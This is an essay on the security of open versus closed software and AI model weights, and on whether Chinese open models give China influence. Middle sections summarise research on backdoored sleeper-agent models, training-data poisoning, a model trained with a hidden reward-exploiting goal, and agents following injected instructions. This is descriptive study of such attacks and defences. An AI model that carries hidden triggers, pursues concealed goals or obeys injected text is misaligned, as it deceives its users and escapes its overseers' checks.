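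Anderson argues that outside testers soon do most of the testing, even though software companies can read their own code. Even if reading the code made a tester 100 times as effective, 50 employees would achieve only as much as 5,000 outsiders, and a large product may have tens of thousands of people trying out early versions.

The result holds if a program has many unrelated bugs, people find them at random, and programmers fix each one immediately. Anderson knows that real software breaks these assumptions, and he thinks the interesting differences between open and closed systems come from how it breaks them. For example, when a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anyone can search open code for places where it works, while attackers need longer to adapt it to a closed program. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about flaws, and Anderson describes some companies that shipped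 fixes only after television coverage. Programmers may write more carefully when they know others will read their code, but paid staff are easier to organise than volunteers.

Attackers have an advantage in either case because they need to find only one flaw. In Anderson's extreme example, a program has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the defender has already found the attacker's bug is about 0.1 percent.

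Comparisons of open and closed software don't clearly show that either is more secure. Anderson cites figures from the early 2000s, when Windows and the open-source GNU/Linux each had about fifty reported security flaws a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so by his formula it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. He suspects that better code or more effective testing made up the difference for GNU/Linux. But counts of reported flaws are a poor measure of security, since a company can repair a closed program without disclosing the flaw.

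In 2011 Guido Schryen, an information systems researcher, compared 17 widely used open and closed programs. He found that whether the code was open mattered less than the type of program in explaining how serious the flaws were, and less than the developers' own policies in explaining their record of fixing them. In a 2010 study of records of attempted attacks, Sam Ransbotham found that attackers exploited flaws in open-source programs sooner and more widely than flaws in closed ones. Both studies are much older than today's AI tools, but they fit Anderson's view that openness alone does little to determine how secure software is.

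### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that programs use to encrypt their connections. In 2011 a German graduate student who worked on it as an unpaid volunteer added a feature for checking that a connection was still alive. One computer sends a short message, states its length, and asks the other to send the message back. The new code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was much longer, and receive other data from the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

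Another OpenSSL developer reviewed the change and approved it. Thousands of large companies then used the code for free, but *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) says none of them took the time to review it. The flaw was in released versions for two years.

Neel Mehta of Google reported the Heartbleed flaw on 1 April 2014, after reading through OpenSSL's code line by line. According to ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files*, he became curious because researchers had found flaws in two similar libraries earlier that year. Two days later, the Finnish company Codenomicon found the same flaw independently. Jussi Eronen, an official at Finland's communications regulator, confirmed this in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (2014). Codenomicon's engineers were working on a tool that tests programs from outside by sending them malformed messages, a method that also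 works on closed software.

Openness let Mehta read the code without permission and let anyone check the repair, but it did not give anyone a reason to look earlier. OpenSSL had received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to TechRadar's *Tech giants spend big to avoid another Heartbleed*. Within weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation started a fund for neglected projects, and OpenForum Europe's *more than a year after heartbleed has anything changed* reports that 19 companies committed almost $4 million to it. Companies that depended on OpenSSL could have paid for a review at any time, but each had an incentive to leave the cost to the others.

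### Log4Shell

Many Java programs use Log4j, a free library, to record events such as failed logins. In July 2013 the library's volunteer maintainers accepted a feature from an outside contributor that let Log4j look up extra information while writing a record. An attacker who got specially written text into the record, for instance by typing it into a login form, could make the server download and run a program. Nobody reported the problem for eight years.

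The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an investigation for the US government, concluded that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have caught the Log4j flaw in 2013. The volunteers who maintained the software had no money for such a review, and they told the Board that automated testing would not have found the flaw.

An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. The volunteers worked on the repair in public, as open-source projects usually do, where their proposed changes were visible from 29 November. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted evidence of a working attack on the messaging service WeChat, and the volunteers released the official repair the next day. The company's post analysed a test version of the repaired library, so the Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone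 had worked out the flaw from the repair, though it could not confirm this. This is the kind of timing problem Anderson described, because the open repair gave attackers a clue before most users had anything to install.

Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempted attacks per second. Defenders often didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j, because the volunteers kept no list of users and other developers had built the library into thousands of products. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Researchers who were now studying the library found four more flaws by the end of December, and each required another round of updates.

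Open code helped during the emergency, because organisations could delete or disable the faulty part themselves while they waited for a supplier's update. The Board also found less damage than many experts had predicted. But it expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, since even a complete repair does not get installed on every machine after it is published.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

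Heartbleed and Log4Shell were honest mistakes, but the flaw in XZ Utils, a set of free tools for compressing files, was deliberate. According to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, someone using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions to the project for nearly two years and earned the right to change its code directly. In early 2024, that person added a backdoor, a hidden way in, that could have given an attacker control of many Linux servers.

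Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on his test systems were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and he traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ. He published his findings on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), before most versions of Linux had adopted the affected releases.

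The attacker had hidden most of the malicious code in files that looked like ordinary test data. The instructions that activated it were in the packaged release but not in the public code that reviewers normally read, so people inspecting only the public code would have missed an essential part of the attack.

Openness helped both the attacker and Freund. The attacker could join the project without an interview or an identity check. Freund could analyze the program without its maker's help, and other people contributed an extracted copy of the malicious code and a script for detecting it in time for his first announcement. Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher. His discovery shows that a curious outsider can find a backdoor in open software, but it depended partly on luck, since a better-written backdoor might not have slowed the logins.

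Keeping source code closed does not prevent this kind of attack. In 2020 hackers put a backdoor into updates for a closed network-management product made by the American company SolarWinds, which then sent the updates to its customers. The security firm FireEye exposed the attack that December, about nine months after the first infected updates, while investigating a breach of its own network. The XZ backdoor was caught sooner, partly by luck, but two cases are too few to show that open projects usually catch backdoors sooner.

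### What AI bug-finding has done to open projects

AI tools have made it much easier to look for flaws, so the best-known open-source projects now get more attention than their maintainers can handle.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, received 181 reports of possible flaws in 2025, about as many as in the two previous years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). Many came from people who had not checked what an AI tool told them. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), an article on Stenberg's blog, states that on 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports because of the junk it received.

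The reports became much better from March. In May Stenberg announced that Anthropic's Mythos had found a flaw in curl, and other researchers examined the program with their own tools. AISLE (2026), a company that sells one of these tools, says it found six flaws, including the oldest yet reported in curl. The project disclosed a record 18 flaws with its next release.

By October curl was receiving about ten reports a day. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that the main maintainers were close to their limits and announced that the project would handle all but the most serious flaws in public, where more volunteers could help check reports and write fixes. He accepted that this would give attackers slightly longer to exploit the less serious flaws, but saw no way to avoid it.

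Much of this work protects few people. In November, Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 security flaws in curl. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team confirmed five, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. But Anthropic had found a high-severity flaw in curl shortly before, so the project could not simply ignore AI reports.

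Larger projects have similar trouble. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were reporting the same flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, maintainers of large projects estimated that almost a third of proposed code changes were AI-generated or low-quality. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that these maintainers worried more about burnout than the code.

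The duplicates are a nuisance, but if several honest researchers find the same flaw with the same tools, an attacker can probably find it too, and repairing it removes something the attacker could have used. Defenders gain very little from each repair in Anderson's example of a million obscure bugs, but much more when both sides' tools find the same few dozen flaws.

Repairs now take more effort than discovery. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. AI can also write repairs, but about half of them failed in research covered by the podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). LWN reported that Stenberg has told audiences that the typical open-source project has a single maintainer.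 Most projects therefore have far less capacity than curl to handle so many reports.

AI shortens the time maintainers have to repair a flaw before attackers exploit it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so it is less useful to keep the details secret until a repair is ready. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses how developers sometimes repair a flaw in the newest code but leave it in the versions people are using. Searching for such gaps used to be very hard but is now easy.

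AI may also weaken Anderson's argument that outsiders do most of the testing. A company with closed code can now privately run thousands of AI testers on it, while attackers have to work from the finished program. Secrecy would then give the company a lasting advantage, if it pays for the testing and fixes the flaws it finds. But if AI becomes as good at analysing finished programs as it is at analysing source code, λ will shrink towards 1 and hiding the code will matter less. No study yet shows which effect is larger.

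### Why weights resemble a finished program more than its source code

Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor. Anyone who has the compiled program can run it, watch it and take it apart. But it is much harder to understand than the source code, partly because the comments and the names programmers gave to variables and functions are usually gone.

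A model's weights are even harder to interpret. A specialist can take apart a compiled program and recover its logic, such as where it compares a password with a stored value. In a language model, each behaviour depends on a vast number of weights, which also affect many other behaviours. Mehta could find OpenSSL's missing check by reading the code because the check belonged in one place, but no one can read the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and find what determines whether it writes safe code.

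Researchers inspect weights by experiment. They give the model inputs, measure what happens inside, change something and measure again. This can produce strong evidence about what the model does in the cases they test, but it cannot show what the model will do in every other case.

Weights have one security advantage over programs. A file in the common safetensors format contains only numbers and their labels, so it cannot run anything by itself. The user chooses the software that runs the model and decides whether to connect it to the internet. If a hospital runs the model on an isolated machine, the model cannot send the hospital's records to its developer, however it was trained. But once the hospital lets the model use email or write software, the hospital has to worry about what the model might do with those abilities.

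### What outsiders have learned from weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the internal patterns that accompany a behaviour. In August 2025 a team led by Anthropic published a method for finding "persona vectors", patterns of activity linked to traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Anthropic keeps the weights of its own models closed, but the team worked on two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which made the research easier for others to repeat. By strengthening or weakening a pattern, the team could make a model show more or less of the trait. It could also flag training examples likely to cause the trait before the model was trained on them.

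Open weights also let outsiders test a model without the developer's involvement. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded several DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers. It found that agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they were reading. Testers did not need the weights to measure this, since the closed American models in the comparison went through the same tests. But because the center ran the DeepSeek models itself, DeepSeek could not watch the tests, block them or change the models partway through.

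In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 percent of the time when given ordinary requests, and about 27 percent of the time when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet, a detail irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike tested the downloaded model to exclude any filters on DeepSeek's own service. It suggested that the increase could be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not claim that anyone had planned it.

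Since R1's files do not change, anyone can repeat CrowdStrike's experiment on the same model. Outsiders often cannot do this with closed models, which developers update or retire. But repeating the experiment would not reveal what caused the results. For that, researchers would need to know how DeepSeek trained the model, which they cannot learn from the weights.

An experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025 measured the value of access more directly. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known errors in the systems that score AI answers, and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, failed. With only four teams, the result is suggestive. The experiment also did not separate the value of the weights from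 that of the data, and one successful method was searching the data, which most open-weight developers keep private.

### Hidden triggers and poisoned data

A model, like a program, can have a backdoor. Some of its training examples teach it to behave differently when a particular word, phrase or situation appears. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that in earlier research, models with backdoors behave normally without this trigger, so ordinary tests show nothing wrong.

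In January 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave one year and deliberately flawed code when it gave another. The behaviour persisted after the usual safety training, especially in the largest models. Training a model against inputs that provoked bad behaviour sometimes made it better at recognising its real trigger, which hid the behaviour when the trigger was absent.

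The researchers in that experiment controlled the training. An outsider may also be able to plant a trigger, because developers collect much of their training text from public websites. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes what were then the largest experiments on this. They used models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, trained on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a trigger at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

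In the main experiments, the planted trigger only made the model produce nonsense, which is easier to teach than subtle sabotage. The largest model was about 200 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and later training might weaken such a trigger. The result is still a reason to doubt that a model is safe merely because its developer is honest, since an American company could publish a poisoned model without knowing it.

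Nobody can rule out a trigger by trying every input. If a model recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of just ten tokens. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists used standard assumptions from cryptography to show that, in theory, someone could plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing would detect. For some simple kinds of model, examining the weights would not reveal it either. No one has shown that the result about weights applies to large language models, but it means that access to weights does not guarantee detection.

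In practice, access to the weights helps detect cruder backdoors. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner for open-weight models. Models with planted triggers tend to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger. The scanner extracts fragments of those examples, feeds them back into the model and looks for unusual internal activity. It needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model could not run it themselves. Microsoft warned that the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response and will not find every backdoor.

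Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese open model to investigate an intrusion. It could run the model in isolation and check its conclusions against the original records, which protected it against many possible triggers, but it could not have certified that the model had none. It could not have certified a closed American model either, and would have had fewer ways to inspect one.

If researchers do find a trigger, the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. Updating is also more work than it was with Log4j, which users could replace without changing the rest of their software. A hospital that has fine-tuned a faulty model must repeat its fine-tuning and testing on the corrected one. If the hospital runs a model that somebody else built from the original, it may never hear about the flaw.

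### What fully open models add

Developers can make a model easier to inspect by publishing its training data and code along with its weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, did this with Olmo 3 in November 2025. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the project, calls the models "fully open". The institute released versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, the text it trained them on, the training code and copies of the models saved at different stages.

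Researchers who notice strange behaviour in Olmo 3 can therefore investigate its cause in ways that CrowdStrike could not with DeepSeek's R1. They can search the training text for a topic, find the stage at which the behaviour appeared, or remove some of the data and train a smaller model to see whether the behaviour goes away. The institute's OlmoTrace tool also finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word.

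Even so, 250 harmful documents would be very hard to spot among trillions of words if they looked ordinary. Publishing the data also doesn't prove that the weights came from it. The XZ attacker exploited a similar mismatch between the code that reviewers could see and the package that users installed. For many programs, users can check for such a mismatch by compiling the public code and comparing the result with the official release. Checking Olmo 3 this way would mean repeating the training run on many data-centre chips. Even then, the new weights probably wouldn't match exactly, because tiny differences in how the chips round and add numbers build up during training.

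Full openness lets competitors copy a model's training recipe as well as the model itself, and it lets copyright owners see which of their works the developer used. The makers of the most capable open models therefore have strong reasons to keep their training data private. For now, the models that outsiders can inspect most thoroughly are less capable than those that most need inspection.

### How improvements return

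Open-source projects also become more secure because users send their repairs back. By late November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record for the project, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. Many had help from AI. A maintainer can read, test and merge each change, and everyone who installs the next release benefits. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* reported that the project also planned to apply 43 security repairs to three older versions for its December release.

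Models have no close equivalent. Fine-tuning a model to correct a fault slightly changes many weights, and the developer cannot tell from those changes what else they affect. Researchers can combine fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, but the improvements may interfere with each other, so researchers have to test whether the combined model keeps them. Most fine-tuned models therefore remain separate copies, and people who download the original don't get the corrections.

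Developers can use outsiders' findings more easily than their modified weights. An outsider can publish a better training method, a set of test questions or a report of a fault, and the developer can use it when training the next model. Fully open projects can also involve outsiders in development. Marin, which Stanford researchers started in 2025, lets people propose training experiments on GitHub and discuss the results in public, much as programmers discuss changes to code. However, the organisation that pays for each large training run decides which suggestions to include. Outsiders can find and describe a fault in an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they have to wait for Moonshot to correct it in the official version.

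## Whether wide use of a country's open models gives it influence

Many businesses and governments outside China now build on Chinese models such as Kimi and Qwen, and some American supporters of open weights fear that China will gain influence as a result. Influence could mean shaping which technical standards other countries follow, what they buy, or how they treat the country that made the model, but wide use does not automatically bring any of these.

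### Downloads, derivatives and hosted use

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and assigned each to a country by its developer's headquarters. They took counts of downloads and derivatives (models adapted from other models) from Hugging Face. They also used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Lambert campaigns for more American open models, and the results support his cause, but he and Brand describe their methods and publish the list of models.

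Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and their lead has grown since.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, Chinese models | 97 million (March 2025) | 1.15 billion (March 2026) |
| Total downloads, American models | 177 million (March 2025) | 723 million (March 2026) |
| Chinese share of new derivatives | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) |
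| Chinese share of open-model use on OpenRouter | 2.8% (late 2024) | 72.7% (January 2026) |

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download. A software company that automatically fetches a small model each time it tests its code can therefore add hundreds of downloads, while a bank that fetches a large model once and copies it to a thousand machines adds one. Hugging Face doesn't count copies from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of its downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models of six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot.

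A high download count therefore shows that people and programs often download a model, but not how many people rely on it or how hard it would be to replace. Scikit-learn, a free machine-learning toolkit that began in French public research, has been downloaded 3.8 billion times, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026). That is more than three times the total for the Chinese models. France gained expertise and a company that maintains the toolkit, but no obvious power over the countries that use it.

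Derivative models are better evidence of commitment because someone has put work into adapting the original. OpenRouter's records measure actual use, but Lambert and Brand had figures only for the ten most-used open models each month. Their percentages also exclude closed models, which handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in a 2025 study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue.

Lambert and Brand also compared models of similar size at the same age. 180 days after release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model in its size class, while DeepSeek's V3.2 never reached the top ten in its class. China's lead comes mostly from Alibaba's many small models. A good American release can still attract users quickly.

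### Which models scientists use

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific papers and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model in their research. Software excluded papers that only mentioned a model or whose authors used one only to help with the writing. In tests, the program that distinguished use from mention was 89 percent accurate.

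Papers that used a single family of models are the most informative, because researchers who compare many models tend to include all the famous ones. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 81 percent of these single-family papers in 2023 but only 44 percent in the first half of 2026. Qwen reached 22 percent, while Meta's Llama fell to 9 percent.

Much of Qwen's growth happened in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37 percent of the 2026 papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9 percent of papers with no visible link to China. Papers in the second group used other open models about twice as often as Chinese ones, and used closed models about 72 percent of the time.

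Dunivin could not find the authors' countries for about a quarter of the single-family papers, and papers come out months after the research. Even so, the results qualify Lambert's argument that research is converging on Qwen. Chinese open models are still a minority choice outside China, although their use there has risen from almost nothing in 2023.

### Why adopters chose these models

In November 2025, TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* reported that AI Singapore had switched from Meta's model to Qwen for SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. SEA-LION is part of a S$70 million government programme, according to *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. AI Singapore had practical reasons for using Qwen. Alibaba had trained it on 119 languages, and the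 new version of SEA-LION handles Thai and Burmese scripts better than its predecessors, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model*. The new version also runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which suits small businesses without data-centre chips.

But AI Singapore kept using other suppliers' models. In early 2026 it had versions of SEA-LION built on Llama, Google's Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus, and planned to add more, according to Thian in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. It had earlier chosen Gemma 2 for similar reasons. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* mentions the model's vocabulary, language understanding and performance for its size.

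Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, describes a Ugandan developer that built Sunflower, a model for several languages, on the Chinese model Qwen 3 but used Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, but it needed less computing power to run, fitted on phones, and could learn speech as well as text, which helps people who read little. Munga argues that African developers choose Chinese technology for what it offers rather than because it is Chinese, and would switch if American companies offered something better.

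The American company Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists three candidates for the base model, all Chinese. Kimi scored 83 percent on a test of coding knowledge, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5 at 79 percent and DeepSeek's V3.2 at 69 percent. DeepSeek did better at keeping track of changes to a file and at predicting Cursor's own code. Cursor chose Kimi for its overall performance and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems.

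Airbnb had simpler reasons for using a Chinese model. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that its customer-service agent "relies a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model", and that the company seldom used OpenAI's latest models in its products because others were faster and cheaper. Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley*, which quotes him, notes that the agent combines 13 models.

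All these adopters wanted an affordable model that suited their work. Customers like these are easy to win with a cheap, capable model, but a competitor can take them the same way.

### Standards and tools

If most programmers learn on one country's models, they may come to treat that country's methods as normal. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a feedback loop in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to more use. It adds that some Chinese advances in model design and training are now industry standards.

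Cursor trained Composer 2 with a modified version of GRPO, a method that DeepSeek's researchers published in 2024. GRPO has the model try each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score better than the average. DeepSeek cannot charge Cursor for the method, withdraw it or stop Cursor from changing it. DeepSeek benefits mainly from prestige, easier recruitment and other people's improvements to the method, though its competitors can use those improvements too.

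A developer gains more control if customers cannot easily leave. The Tony Blair Institute uses the term horizontal lock-in for when companies build so many products around one family of models that switching becomes expensive. Customers on OpenRouter have switched quickly. Meta's share of open-model use there fell from 37 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's fell from 76 percent in June to 31 percent the following January, when a Xiaomi model released in December had 27 percent. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and a hospital that has tested and fine-tuned one model would switch more slowly. Still, Europe's share of new derivatives fell from 58 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent two years later, so fine-tuning did not keep developers loyal to the French company Mistral.

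Companies can also set standards while keeping their models' weights closed. Anthropic, which has never released a model's weights, created the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data. The Tony Blair Institute says the protocol makes models easier to swap.

### Demand for the maker's chips

A country could also use free models to sell its hardware. To run a model efficiently on a particular chip, engineers have to write low-level programs for that chip. When a developer publishes a model, any chipmaker can write and test these programs. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) lists this help for Chinese chipmakers among Beijing's reasons for supporting open weights. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, Huawei announced support for it on its Ascend chips the same day.

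The Tony Blair Institute uses the term "vertical lock-in" for the dependence that results when a customer adopts a model together with the cloud service, chips and software its supplier recommends, and then finds it hard to replace any of them. Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and other African countries. This is evidence of an attempt to create such dependence, but sales figures would be needed to show that it worked.

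Many people who use Chinese models run them on American chips. Cursor trained its version of Kimi, Moonshot's free model, on Nvidia's B300s, so Kimi created business for an American chipmaker. DeepSeek has also needed Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems, and used Huawei's to run it.

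Huawei benefits most inside China, where American export controls limit the competition. Abroad, China's shortage of advanced chips limits how much Huawei can sell. A customer who can get Nvidia's chips does not need Huawei's to run DeepSeek, because the weights work on both. Chinese developers could tie their models more closely to Chinese chips by designing them to run poorly on foreign hardware, but they would lose many of the users they are trying to win.

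### Dependence on the next version

If new releases stopped, adopters of open models would lose the training that developers like Alibaba do for them, as AI Singapore's work on Qwen shows. Alibaba trained the original model on 36 trillion tokens, and AI Singapore added about 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, or about 1/360 as many. AI Singapore could not easily have done Alibaba's training itself. When Alibaba released a newer Qwen, AI Singapore built its next version on that model, according to *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*.

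China may not keep releasing its best models. Officials reportedly met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access, according to Hsu's *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source but also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

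If Beijing offered new weights only to friendly countries, it could ask for something in return. How much it could get would depend on the alternatives to Chinese models. A country that needs a small model for local languages could use Gemma, as the Ugandan developer did. Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's paper that his country chose Gemma for its national model. A company that needs the strongest open model has fewer options, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is well ahead of the best American and European open models on the Artificial Analysis index.

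Adopters of an open model can also manage without its next version for a while. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a substantial improvement on Composer 2 that came from better training of the same Kimi K2.5 files. Meanwhile, Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* suggests that Cursor may soon stop relying on Moonshot, Kimi's developer, altogether, but few companies or governments have a partner with as much computing power as SpaceXAI.

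Beijing would also find it hard to repeat a threat to withhold new models, because the first threat would give customers everywhere a reason to find another supplier and American companies a reason to compete for their business.

### Values and censorship

Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to reflect "core socialist values". Developers meet this requirement partly through training, so the effects remain in the downloaded weights. In September 2025 tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The center belongs to a government that competes with China, but other researchers can repeat its tests.

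People who have a model's weights can change how it answers. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity identified about 300 topics that DeepSeek's R1 avoided or answered in line with Chinese policy. It retrained the model on about 40,000 questions and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity reported that the new version answered the questions fully and reasoned as well as before.

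Retraining works best on problems that somebody has thought to look for. A refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings is much easier to notice than a slight bias in how a model summarises a trade dispute. Small developers may not check for such problems at all. CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote worse code when a request mentioned Tibet, which shows that political training may affect tasks where nobody would expect it to.

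Some adopters want to change the values in all foreign models, including American ones. Mark Pereira of AI Singapore told Thian that developers mostly train their models for safety in English, so users can sometimes get harmful answers by asking in a Southeast Asian language. AI Singapore has built a separate filter, SEA-Guard, that judges such requests by regional standards.

How much a model's political bias matters depends on what it is used for. Cursor's customers want working code and will rarely ask about Taiwan, but a school that uses a model to teach history has good reason to worry. The American tests measured only what the models wrote. To show that censored models give China influence, researchers would also have to measure whether people who use them change their opinions.

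### Goodwill

Governments may think better of a country that gives them useful technology. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) argue that China hopes to gain influence by spreading its technology. They argue that the United States should respond by supporting its own open models and encouraging companies to license them generously.

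China's offer fits what some countries say they want. In *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, Zenobia Chan argues that the region needs locally relevant, always available and politically accessible AI more than it needs the most capable model. Free weights meet the last two needs well. American closed models look less dependable after the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026.

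But people won't feel grateful to a country for a model they don't know they are using. A traveller who writes to Airbnb's customer service is unlikely to know that Qwen helps write the answers. Cursor's customers didn't know at first which model Composer 2 was built on, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. If Cursor kept quiet because it thought the model's origin would put customers off, the origin was a liability. Developers do know which models they are using, and Chinese companies have earned their respect, but Munga's account of African developers suggests that respecting a model doesn't make them loyal to the country it came from.

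### Less leverage and less money than a hosted service

A closed developer has much more direct power over its customers than an open one. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. Moonshot could not cut off Cursor in the same way, because Cursor already had the weights of Moonshot's Kimi model. If a customer rents a Chinese model from an American host such as Databricks, the power to cut off that customer lies with the host and with the US government, which can order the host to do so.

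The two kinds of influence conflict. Open weights would lose much of their appeal if their maker found a way to withdraw them. A hosted service gives its maker more leverage over each customer, but it also gives cautious customers a reason to use something else.

Closed developers also earn far more. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open models cost 70 to 90 percent less than closed models of equal ability. One of them, by Nagle and Yue, put the average price of closed models at about six times that of open ones. If closed models handle 80 percent of the traffic at six times the price, they earn 96 percent of the revenue (0.8 × 6 = 4.8 units, compared with 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 units for open models).

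Company accounts show a similar gap, though the clearest comparison is from 2024. Z.ai had revenue of about $43 million that year and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, about $31 million, according to their Hong Kong listing prospectuses. OpenAI says its revenue was then running at $6 billion a year. The comparison isn't exact, since Z.ai made most of its money by installing models for Chinese customers and MiniMax by selling apps. Much of the money from open models also goes to companies that host them but didn't make them, as happened with open databases.

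China might gain anyway if its free models damage American companies' profits. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) argues that Chinese models, which Airbnb and Coinbase now use, undermine the roughly $700 billion that American companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* estimates that these models offer about 90 percent of the capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

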